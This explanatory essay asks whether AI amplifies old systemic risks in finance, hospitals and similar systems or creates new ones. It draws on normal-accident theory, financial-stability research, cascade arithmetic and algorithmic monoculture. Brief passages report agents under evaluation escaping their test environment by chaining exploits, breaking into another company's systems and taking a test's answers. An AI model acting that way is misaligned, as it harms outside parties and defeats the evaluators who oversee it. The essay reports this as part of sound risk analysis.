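# Whether AI amplifies existing systemic risks in high-stakes decision systems or creates new ones

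## Systemic risk and high-stakes decision systems before AI

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads and stops the whole system from doing its job. Economists developed the idea for banking, where the collapse of one lender can bring down others that had seemed sound. It applies equally to power grids, hospitals, public agencies and military early-warning networks. Each of these depends on a high-stakes decision system, meaning the people, rules and machines that together produce decisions whose errors are serious or hard to reverse.

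Artificial intelligence has begun to take over parts of that work. Some people think it mainly makes old weaknesses worse, while others think it adds weaknesses that no bank or hospital had before. Both views depend on an account of how such systems failed without AI, which the study of financial crises and the sociology of industrial accidents together provide.

### Losses, triggers and vulnerabilities

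Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term through economics and financial law. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, is "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in single parts. Schwarcz put the weight on the chain: one event sets off successive losses along a line of institutions or markets. The EU regulation on financial stability adds a test of severity, since the disruption must be capable of serious harm to the wider economy. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase more narrowly, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.)

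The crisis of 2007–09 shows why none of these definitions simply adds up losses. *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012), a speech Bernanke gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, compares two busts. The fall of dot-com shares a few years before the crisis destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, but only a short, mild recession followed. Subprime mortgages, the home loans whose losses set off the later crisis, totaled well under $1 trillion outstanding in 2007, according to figures from the time. Bernanke noted that it is not especially rare for world stock markets to lose more in one day than investors lost on subprime loans in the whole crisis.

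He attributed the difference to who bore the losses. Many kinds of investors held dot-com shares, so the losses were spread thinly. The mortgage losses fell on a few banks, brokers and investment vehicles that relied largely on borrowed money, much of it due within days or weeks. Some of them had to sell assets at fire-sale prices. Those sales lowered the value of other investors' assets, lenders grew nervous and withdrew funding, and more firms had to sell.

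Bernanke distinguished triggers from vulnerabilities. A trigger is the event that sets off a failure, such as the subprime losses. A vulnerability is a lasting feature of a system that lets a small failure become a large one, such as heavy borrowing or dependence on a single supplier. In a May 2013 speech, which Wrightson (2013) reposted, he called vulnerabilities "preexisting features" of the financial system and listed interconnectedness and complexity among them.

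In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow illustrates the difference between a trigger and a vulnerability with the example of someone trying to get to a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, and in the rush that follows, the person leaves the keys behind the locked door. The neighbour's car is out of order, the buses are on strike, and the strike has left no taxis available. The cracked pot is the trigger, and the vulnerability is a set of backups that looked separate but could fail together, as the buses and taxis did. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, each failure was trivial and had a backup, so the cause lies in the structure. A sturdier pot would have saved that interview, but the same vulnerability would have remained for the next one.

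### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted on March 28, 1979. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course text on *Normal Accidents*, describes what happened. A leak of perhaps a cup of water produced a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the loop that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed.

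All this took thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about 32,000 gallons of coolant. The operators, following their training, cut back the emergency water because a gauge reading suggested that a tank was about to overfill. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived was the first to see what was wrong. Perrow adds in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, that the crew could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone, and that three of the four had happened before.

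Perrow identified two properties from this, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, because the parts share a common component, sit in feedback loops or report their state only indirectly. Tight coupling means that processes are linked so closely in time and sequence that there is little slack to stop a failure, because nobody can pause the process, reorder it or use a substitute that the designers did not provide. The two properties vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take a class and the dean can reverse a bad decision the next month. Perrow classified nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled.

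Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He started from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect, so small failures occur all the time. Designers add safeguards, but only against the combinations of failures they can foresee. In a complex system, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets the effects spread before anyone understands them. Adding more safeguards adds more parts, which can interact in more ways. Reorganising the staff also presents a dilemma. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because only people at the top see the whole process, but complex systems need local discretion, because only people near the fault can make sense of it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both.

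Perrow used "normal" to describe accidents that are built into the system, and he expected them to be rare. He proposed abandoning some systems, shrinking others, or redesigning them as separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Perrow (2011) still held in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that some complex systems "are just too dangerous to exist".

Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. In 2011 he presented the Fukushima meltdown as the kind of cascade that normal accidents lead to. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) no longer counted it as a normal accident, because the plant's owner had by then admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and a normal accident requires that everyone was trying hard to be safe. He also excluded Chernobyl, and he judged the 2008 financial crisis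 in much the same way because many people had seen it coming. But he held that tight coupling let the failures of 2008 cascade, which means that coupling can turn a foreseeable and preventable mistake into a catastrophe. This part of the theory is more useful for studying what AI does to such systems, and it holds whether or not the accident was inevitable.

### The organisations that seldom failed

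Some organisations run hazardous operations at high speed every day and hardly ever have a serious accident. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studied three cases: a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers' good performance was the hardest to explain, because almost the entire crew changes every forty months or so, many of those on deck are new to the work, and no single person knows every task. The paper credited it to constant retraining and to an informal pattern of authority quite unlike the Navy's formal one. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and is not punished for being wrong. When one ship lost two weeks of its preparation to save money, the risks to crew and equipment rose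 visibly.

Later researchers condensed such findings into five habits, which Dietterich (2018) restated for computer scientists in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. These organisations treat near misses as signs of flaws they have not yet found. They keep rival interpretations of an event alive, maintain a small group that watches the whole operation, practise improvising, and give decisions to whoever has the expertise. This last habit is also their answer to Perrow's dilemma, since decisions can be made locally if everyone shares the same training and goals.

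The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but these totals don't show how much of the fall came from good habits. They aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew in each year, and over the same decades carriers gained angled decks, better catapults and optical landing aids.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticized both the normal accident and high reliability schools, chiefly because neither had defined coupling carefully. Perrow's chart put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet airlines have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow himself had conceded that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from how often they failed, which would make the argument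 circular. The high reliability school treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that people had mastered, but Leveson and colleagues argued that it is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample distance between planes.

They also objected that the school had picked organisations for their good records and then credited those records to whatever practices it found there. Those organisations had stable, well-understood technology, and safety was almost their whole purpose. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original research looked at subunits that did not necessarily represent the larger organisation. Even the sailor's power to halt a landing depends on the empty sea, where a plane can nearly always be waved off safely. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off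 from a crossing runway.

High-reliability researchers and Perrow also disagreed about backups. The researchers recommend duplicate equipment and duplicate checks, while Perrow thought these could add complexity and false confidence. Leveson and colleagues argued that each side was right about some kinds of failure. Duplication protects against random breakdowns of parts, but it fails when the same cause disables every copy. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup seal, but cold caused both seals to fail, and trust in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch.

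*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports an attempt to reconcile the two schools. An organisation may begin as highly reliable, then drift from its written procedures as uneventful years make shortcuts look harmless, leaving it unprepared when it suddenly needs tight coordination. This is plausible, but it allows defenders of high-reliability theory to say that any organisation that had an accident was no longer highly reliable, in which case no accident could count against the theory. The debate still supports two more modest conclusions. Coupling depends on design and can change, and skilled people prevent accidents where they have time, authority and a technology they understand.

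### What a machine takes over

A decision passes through five steps, each done by a person or a machine: sensing the situation, interpreting it, recommending a course of action, authorising it and executing it. The automation level is how far a machine carries a decision through these steps without human action, from giving advice to executing alone.

In Dietterich's example of face recognition by the South Wales Police, machines handle only the early steps. Cameras scan a crowd, software flags a face as matching a wanted person, and an alarm in effect recommends a stop. Officers can then decide whether to make it. Over 15 deployments, the police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten were wrong. Dietterich did not know the force's procedures, but thought that careful human checks could make such a system reliable. He then considered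 the same software in a body camera worn by an officer facing someone who may be armed. The officer would still formally authorise every action, but would have no time to check anything.

Each step that passes to a machine removes a different chance to catch an error. Automating sensing removes the person who might check the valve itself instead of its indicator light. Automating interpretation removes the colleague who reads the same signal differently. A machine that makes recommendations also determines which options people consider. Automatic authorisation removes the pause in which a person can refuse, and automatic execution removes the chance to stop halfway.

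The Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and colleagues discuss, was too far away for a person to be involved in any step of its descent. Its legs gave off false signals as they unfolded, and the software interpreted these as touchdown and shut off the engines. The craft crashed even though every component had worked as specified. Boeing's 737 MAX did have pilots on board. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down whenever a single sensor reported too steep a climb, and in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor data were wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neither crew managed to override the program in time.

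### From fixed rules to agents

Both programs were fixed-rule automation, in which engineers wrote down in advance which signal should lead to which action. A situation may arise that the engineers did not expect, but anyone can read the rule afterwards and see what went wrong. Thermostats also follow fixed rules, as did most control systems until engineers began to build controllers that adjust themselves to incoming data. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how, in the 1970s and 1980s, a self-adjusting controller could run smoothly for a long time, receive too little variation in its data to keep its estimates accurate, and break without warning into wild oscillation. Simpler controllers did not have this fault.

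In machine-learned prediction, a program fits a statistical pattern to past cases instead of following a rule that someone wrote. It then gives new cases a score or a label, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Such programs can fail in ways that people find bizarre. Williams and Yampolskiy cite image classifiers that scored well on test data and then mislabelled a picture after a change to one pixel. The prediction is only an interpretation or a recommendation unless someone connects it to an action.

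Language models learn to produce text from large bodies of existing text, which makes them far less specialised. The same model can summarise a patient's record and draft a letter refusing a loan, and it can state falsehoods fluently in both. An agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, run code or send a payment, then look at the result and choose its next action. It can therefore cover all five steps, including actions that nobody listed in advance. Barkett and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped their test environment by chaining software exploits and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An experiment on a score that a doctor can ignore is weak evidence about such agents, and a trading program with fixed rules is only slightly better evidence.

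Dietterich gave an early version of the amplifier claim when he wrote that AI, like earlier technologies, magnifies the failures of the organisations that use it. The full claim is that AI makes harm more likely or more severe through existing weaknesses, and adds no fundamentally new ones. It does so by making decisions depend more on one another or on a shared source (interdependence), leaving people less time to notice and stop a failure (speed), and letting machines carry decisions further without human action (automation).

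## What it means for AI to amplify a risk

The amplifier claim rests on four premises:

1. High-stakes decision systems had structural vulnerabilities before AI.
2. AI increases interdependence, speed and automation in those systems.
3. These increases make harm through the old vulnerabilities more likely or more severe.
4. AI's own faults cause systemic harm only through those vulnerabilities.

The 2007–09 financial crisis and the Three Mile Island accident establish the first premise. The second and third depend on how people use AI, so they may be true of one bank or hospital but not another. Even if all three held everywhere, they would show only that AI makes some old risks worse, which hardly anyone denies. The fourth premise is contested. Someone can reject it, accept the other three, and still think that AI also creates new weaknesses.

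The fourth premise also matters most in practice. If it is true, regulators can guard against AI failures they cannot foresee, because any failure inside a model still has to spread through a weakness they already know how to look for, such as heavy borrowing or reliance on a single supplier. If it is false, AI could cause a whole group of banks to fail even if they had passed every existing check.

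### Danielsson and Uthemann on old and new causes

The economists Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, built a game-theoretic model in which AI amplifies weaknesses that the financial system already has (*Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, 2024). In a July 2024 column, they wrote that AI "will not create new fundamental causes of crises". They named three existing causes. Excessive borrowing lets a small shock ruin an institution. Self-preservation drives everyone in a crisis towards cash and assets they can sell immediately. Opacity makes firms mistrust one another under stress. Danielsson and Uthemann attribute almost every financial crisis since 1763, the year they give for the first modern one, to these three causes.

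Danielsson and Uthemann did not think that AI would always make matters worse. If the programs at enough institutions predict that prices will recover, they will buy while prices are low, and no crisis will follow. So in their view the third premise holds only under some conditions.

Four months earlier, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) had seemed to contradict the fourth. *How AI can undermine financial stability* warned that AI would "create new threats to financial stability". The column's abstract, published by the Financial Markets Group, a research centre at the London School of Economics, states even more bluntly that AI worsens existing channels of instability "and creates new ones".

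Judging by their lists of channels, they do not seem to have changed their minds between March and July. In March they listed four: malicious use, misinformed use, AI that pursues the wrong objective or evades control, and the dependence of many firms on a few similar models. In July they listed almost exactly the same four, this time as ways AI could worsen the old causes. The March abstract had already attributed all four to AI's weaknesses interacting with economic ones, such as the pressure on each firm to do what its rivals are doing.

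Their later writing fits the same reading. Danielsson (2025) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* that AI "introduces novel stability risks". The joint paper, as revised in May 2025, begins with "new and poorly understood threats" and reports in the next sentence that AI amplifies existing vulnerabilities. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from August 2026, concludes that AI amplifies familiar vulnerabilities and does not replace them. Because the joint paper makes both claims in consecutive sentences, the different wordings probably don't reflect changes of view. They more likely saw the threats and channels as new but the underlying weaknesses as familiar.

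Danielsson's slides list "four fundamental systemic vulnerabilities": cyber attacks that strike when markets are already under stress, reliance on the same few AI models, supervisors who cannot keep up with the AI used by the firms they watch, and AI control over banks' cash. None of the four appeared among the fundamental causes listed in 2024, and at least three could not have existed in 1763. He may be using "fundamental" more loosely in a lecture, but the whole claim depends on that word, and neither author has defined it precisely enough to settle what belongs on the list.

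Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) concludes that AI is likely to amplify existing threats, but limits this claim to "current forms of AI" and treats the arrival of AI that surpasses human thinking as unpredictable.

### Where a risk can be new

A failure can be new at three levels: the component fault within one part, the route by which the failure spreads to other parts, and the pattern of collapse across the whole system, such as a bank run or a blackout.

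A fraud from 1814, described in Danielsson's slides, helps to separate the component fault, the route and the pattern. A man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rose until the hoax was exposed. Danielsson's modern counterpart is a deepfake, a forged recording made with AI, which appears to show that a bank is failing. The component fault is new, since nobody could forge such a recording in 1814. The route is old, because a rumour still spreads among people who act on it before anyone can check it, though it now spreads in seconds. The pattern is a bank run, which is older than either hoax.

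Other cases are harder to classify. Danielsson also describes trading programs that keep learning while they trade. When one program withdraws money from a market, prices move. The others treat that move as information and follow, and the experience changes how they will act next time. The programs in effect train one another "through a channel no human designed", and supervisors may not notice. No component needs to be faulty, and the pattern is the familiar rush to leave the market. Human traders have always watched prices for hints of what others know, and they also learn from crashes. The route therefore looks old, although people understand less of what passes through it. It would count as new if someone showed that the programs arrive at joint behaviour that traders watching the same prices would not.

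New component faults do not refute the claim that AI amplifies existing risks, because the fourth premise already grants that AI has faults of its own. An image classifier that changes its answer when one pixel changes is bizarre, but that does not settle how far the damage can spread. The overall pattern of a collapse does not refute the claim either, but only because whole systems collapse in few ways and almost any disaster resembles an earlier one. The real disagreement is therefore about the routes by which failures spread through a system, since a structural vulnerability is what allows them to spread.

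### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for continuity, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, extends well beyond finance. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both technologies transformed society, but Narayanan and Kapoor call them "normal" because people and institutions adapted to them over decades and stayed in control.

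Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these still used statistical methods that were decades old. They see safety as a major reason, and give the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

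They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with serious ones, and a program that took its instructions too literally would fail those early trials. Partly for this reason, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may turn out to be zero, as it may for an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have not yet measured well. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. They worry more about systemic risks such as inequality, entrenched discrimination and the erosion of trust, where AI is "merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society".

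That phrase concerns slow social harms rather than the sudden failure of a market or a hospital, so it differs from the amplifier claim it resembles. For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation and slow adoption, which affect how much harm AI does but don't show what kind of weakness it acts on. They also exclude military AI. Their point about early trials looks weaker after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Danielsson's slides, OpenAI's models broke in to get the answers to a test they were taking, so they caused harm during the trial, before anyone had trusted them with a serious task.

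Several critics dispute the argument that AI is a normal technology because its adoption will be slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that adoption will be slow, along with five other theses, including one that people can give low priority to a category of speculative risks.

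The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's economic effects are slow but still thought AI abnormal, because its risks can emerge without warning even to its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they conceded that the internet "created entirely new classes of attacks", such as worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. For a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs, and payments to people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

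So a technology they count as normal opened a new route for failures. AI could therefore be normal in their sense even if the fourth premise is false. They don't seem committed to that premise anyway, since *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that institutions will have to react to effects nobody can foresee. They defend a view about how well societies can cope, and a society can cope well even when new vulnerabilities appear.

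### A test that could refute the claim

Whether a failure seems new can depend on how broadly it is described. Suppose five hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and a bad update makes it miss strokes in all five on the same morning. The failure has no precedent before AI if it is described as a faulty update to a diagnostic model. But it is also a case of dependence on one supplier, similar to a contaminated batch of a drug that all five had ordered. More broadly still, it is a case of connected parts failing together, as in many earlier disasters.

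Any risk can look old if it is described vaguely enough, or new if it is described in enough detail. The three causes that Danielsson and Uthemann name are fairly vague. They concede this when they write that crises remain hard to prevent, although the causes are always the same, because the crises themselves differ so much. Knowing only that opacity is dangerous does not help a bank supervisor decide where to inspect.

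The remedy is to fix the description before looking at the failure, and to make it specific enough for an inspector to check. "Opacity" will not do, but "more than half of these banks buy their risk model from one supplier" will. So will the share of a bank's funding that lenders can withdraw within a week, or the number of minutes staff have to stop an automatic order. With such a list in hand, a researcher can compare four cases:

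| | Listed vulnerabilities present | Listed vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | The baseline level of systemic harm | Little or no systemic harm |
| **With AI** | More harm than the baseline, if the third premise is true | Little or no systemic harm, if the fourth premise is true |

A researcher could test the fourth premise by giving AI systems to ten lenders that have long-term funding, separate suppliers and a compulsory one-day pause before any large sale, then introducing a fault. If the lenders still fail together, the premise is false, at least for the vulnerabilities that these safeguards remove. If they fail together only after the researcher switches them back to short-term funding, the premise has survived the test. Simulations and staff drills can approximate this experiment, but actual incidents rarely can, because nobody sees what the same system would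 have done without AI.

A defender of the claim might respond to a bad result by pointing to an old weakness that the list left out. That may be fair once, and the next trial should include that weakness. But if this happens after every trial, no result can count against the claim, just as no accident can count against high-reliability theory if its defenders blame every accident on drift.

The phrase "already existed" is also ambiguous. Suppose the ten lenders used to employ their own analysts, then all switch to one AI model. They now depend on a single supplier, a weakness that banks elsewhere have had for decades. If a vulnerability must have existed in the same system, AI has created one here and the amplifier claim is false, but if it only has to be of a known kind, this example does not refute the claim. The second reading is fairer, since the claim denies only *fundamentally* new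 weaknesses, but it makes the claim less reassuring. A hospital director told that AI merely amplifies existing risks may wrongly conclude that a hospital with no such weakness today has nothing to worry about.

### Eleven features and five old risks

The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole, has come closest to an item-by-item survey. In a report by its scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, asked whether AI amplifies old systemic risks or creates new ones. They drew up a table with eleven existing features of AI and two potential ones, and set them against five sources of systemic risk:

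- liquidity mismatches and information sensitivity, where lenders can withdraw money that a bank has tied up for years, and bad news may prompt them to
- common exposure, where many firms stand to lose from the same event
- interconnectedness
- lack of substitutability, where nobody can take over the work of a firm that fails
- leverage and procyclicality, where borrowing grows in good times and shrinks abruptly in bad ones

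A grey cell in the table marks a perceived link between a feature of AI and a source of systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI affects all five sources. The concentration of AI among a few providers and the uniformity of models each affect four. AI's untested legal status affects only one, lack of substitutability. Eleven of the thirteen features contribute to liquidity mismatches, and eleven to common exposure.

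A grey cell means that the feature "either amplifies or creates" the risk, but the shading does not distinguish between the two. It also does not show how strong the effect is. According to the paper, a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four.

Cecchetti and colleagues' explanations are more informative than the shading. They point to precedents for at least six of the eleven existing features, which look like cases of amplification. Concentration predates AI, since about 90% of personal computers run on Microsoft's or Apple's operating systems. Uniformity does too, since four suppliers already hold more than half the market for financial risk management systems, and people in finance learned from the same textbooks. Fast trading programs caused sudden crashes before the recent advances in AI. In 2008, the insurer AIG had exposures that even its trading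 partners could not see.

Elsewhere the authors do see differences. They think AI gives criminals more power than earlier technologies did to manipulate people through their biases and trust. They also observe that people who cannot explain a decision still had reasons for it, whereas a model is inscrutable because it is so complex. Both differences concern the component, though, and the damage the authors describe still spreads through crowded positions and runs. The two potential features are AI that escapes human control and complete human dependence on AI, which the authors separate from problems of speed, opacity and complexity.

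Even so, the table could never have shown a fundamentally new source of risk, because all five columns come from finance as it was before AI. The table links every feature, including loss of control, to at least one old source, which is some evidence for the fourth premise. But "interconnectedness" is so broad that it would be surprising if any feature had failed to fit somewhere. To turn the table into a test, someone would have to replace the columns with conditions that an inspector could check and then look for harm where those conditions are absent.

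Cecchetti and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI moves familiar risks to places where regulators have little authority or visibility, which a choice between "amplifies" and "creates" leaves out. The companies that build the models are not financial institutions, and most are based outside the EU. A bank supervisor may understand dependence on a single supplier very well but have no power to inspect that supplier.

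### Crossing the threshold

So far, any increase in an existing risk has counted as amplification, however large. This definition fits cascades less well, because a small increase in risk can change how a system behaves.

Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then causes R others, those cause R² more between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1.

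R depends on how many links each part has to others and on how often a failure crosses a link. If the chance is 5% per link, a purely illustrative figure, then R is 0.05 times the number of links:

| Links per part | R | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | No finite value |

Going from 10 links to 16 adds three expected failures, while going from 16 to 19 adds fifteen. The formula breaks down at 20 links. Beyond that point, some cascades would never end in a system with unlimited parts. About one initial failure in ten would start such a cascade with 21 links, and about six in ten would with 30. In a real system, the cascade stops when there are no more parts to break or when someone cuts it off.

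AI can raise R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, in more than one way. Shared models and suppliers add links between components, and speed and automation leave people less chance to stop a failure before it crosses a link. If each component has 16 links and the chance that a failure crosses a link rises from 5% to 6%, R rises from 0.8 to 0.96 and the expected total number of failures rises from 5 to 25.

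The arithmetic assumes that links act independently and that each failure reaches parts that no other failure has reached. Neither assumption holds in real networks. Two banks often have the same trading partners, so a cascade repeatedly reaches parts that have already failed, which slows it. A shared model can make many links fail at the same moment. For a given R, this leaves the average unchanged but makes outcomes more extreme, with more failures that do not spread and more that spread very far.

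Physicists call a sudden change of behaviour at a threshold a phase transition, as when water freezes. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to AI models gaining new abilities as they grow. They separately warn about cascades between networks, where a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes further power cuts. R = 1 can also be compared to a phase transition. Failures die out by themselves when R is below 1, and a manager can budget for the average loss. Once R exceeds 1, one minor fault can take down much of the system, and the average of past losses no longer helps predict future ones.

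This vulnerability is new to the system but not new in kind. An R above 1 meets the definition of a structural vulnerability, and the system's R was not above 1 at 19 links. But borrowing alone can push a financial system over that threshold, and fire sales did much the same in 2008 without AI. The refutation test leads to the same conclusion, because the cascade dies out when the links are removed and the AI remains.

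Crossing R = 1 is therefore still amplification, even though a small change can have a disproportionately large effect. How much harm AI adds depends on how close the system already was to the threshold. One extra link raises the expected number of failures from 2 to about 2.2 in a system that had 10 links, but makes it infinite in a system that had 19. The managers of the second system might not have noticed the danger, because even with 19 links more than a third of initial failures cause no others.

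## Interdependence through shared models and suppliers

AI can push a system towards that threshold by making its parts depend more on one another. If institutions share an AI supplier, an outage there can leave all of them without the service. If they share a model or its training data, the service can keep running but give all of them the same wrong answer. Even separate models from rival companies can give the same wrong answers, because they learned from similar text.

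A hospital can guard against an outage by keeping a second supplier on standby. The second supplier offers little protection against wrong answers if its product is built on the same model, and even a separate model won't help if it fails on the same patients.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that brought down millions of Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Cecchetti and colleagues, who misdate the outage to 2025, cite it as a case of a critical service with very few suppliers. The outage was a correlated failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a cause, since all the customers had received the same update. In a cascade, the fault would have spread from one customer to another.

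This outage could have happened without AI, and finance already relied on a few software firms. Three suppliers hold more than 60% of the market for financial reporting and analytics software, and the market for risk management systems is similarly concentrated. If AI makes institutions more interdependent, it adds to interdependence that is already high.

Few companies can afford to build a leading model, and Cecchetti and colleagues report that thousands of businesses already use models that trace back to a very small number of providers. Switching providers is also costly. The range of uses for each model may matter even more. A risk management package serves the risk department, but a bank can use one language model to catch fraud, answer customers, check compliance and write software. A fault in that model affects departments that used to fail separately. Kolt and colleagues argue that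 the same applies across whole sectors, because developers adapt one general model to many purposes and a minor defect can carry over into all of them.

The Bank of England also warned in July 2026 that an outage or cyber attack at one AI or cloud provider could disrupt several financial institutions at once, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Accelerate the Next Financial Crisis, Bank of England Warns*. The Bank said disruption could spread faster once something else had triggered a crisis, but it did not predict that AI would trigger the next one.

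An AI fault can also be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike fault. Users notice when their computers crash, but a model that scores one type of borrower inaccurately keeps producing scores that look normal.

The extent of this dependence is uncertain. Cecchetti and colleagues reproduce a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, in which most neither used AI nor planned to use it soon, and very few used language models. They caution that these figures were probably out of date when they wrote. In a 2024 survey of European insurers, half used AI in non-life insurance. The second premise, that AI increases interdependence, is probably true in many places, but these surveys do not show how many firms rely on the same supplier.

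### Ten institutions and one model

Suppose ten institutions each make a serious error on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten err on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so in practice this would never happen.

Suppose all ten institutions adopt the same model, and it accounts for half of each institution's errors. The model fails on 0.5% of days, and all ten institutions fail on those days.

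| | Independent errors | Half of errors from a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given institution errs | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of errors a day, across all ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one error | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance that all ten err on a given day | 10⁻²⁰ | About 1 in 200 |

An inspector who checked each institution separately would find no change. One who counted trouble-free days would even see their share rise from about 90% to almost 95%, because errors that used to fall on different days now fall on the same one. A trial of 60 working days might not reveal the problem either, because there is about a three-in-four chance that no joint failure occurs in that time.

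This makes the system more dangerous only if ten errors on one day do more harm than ten errors spread over ten days. If scanning software fails at one of a city's ten hospitals, ambulances can take patients to the other nine, but if it fails at all ten, there is nowhere to take them. Ten wrong parking fines cost drivers the same total whether the city issues them on one day or over a month. The third premise, that greater interdependence makes harm more likely or more severe, therefore holds for the hospitals in this example but not for the parking fines.

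The comparison with 10⁻²⁰ also exaggerates the effect of AI, because institutions already shared training and software, so their errors were never fully independent. If common causes accounted for a tenth of those errors, all ten institutions were already failing together on one day in 1,000. A shared model that raises this to one day in 200 makes joint failures five times as frequent, which is a serious increase but far smaller than the one implied by assuming independence.

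A better shared model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the model fails on only 0.1% of days, each institution's error rate falls from 1% to about 0.6%, which gives every director a good reason to adopt it, but all ten institutions still fail together on those days.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes decisions worse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The usual worry is that something unexpected will make that algorithm fail everywhere at once, just as one disease can destroy the whole harvest of a farm that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

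In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Every ranking contains errors, but the algorithm's contains fewer. The two human evaluators err independently, whereas firms that both use the algorithm receive the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

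The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm's more accurate ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a human evaluator might have ranked a different candidate first. Under the conditions of the proof, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on the same list. Using the same algorithm therefore loses the value of a second opinion, but a firm will accept that loss if the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for it.

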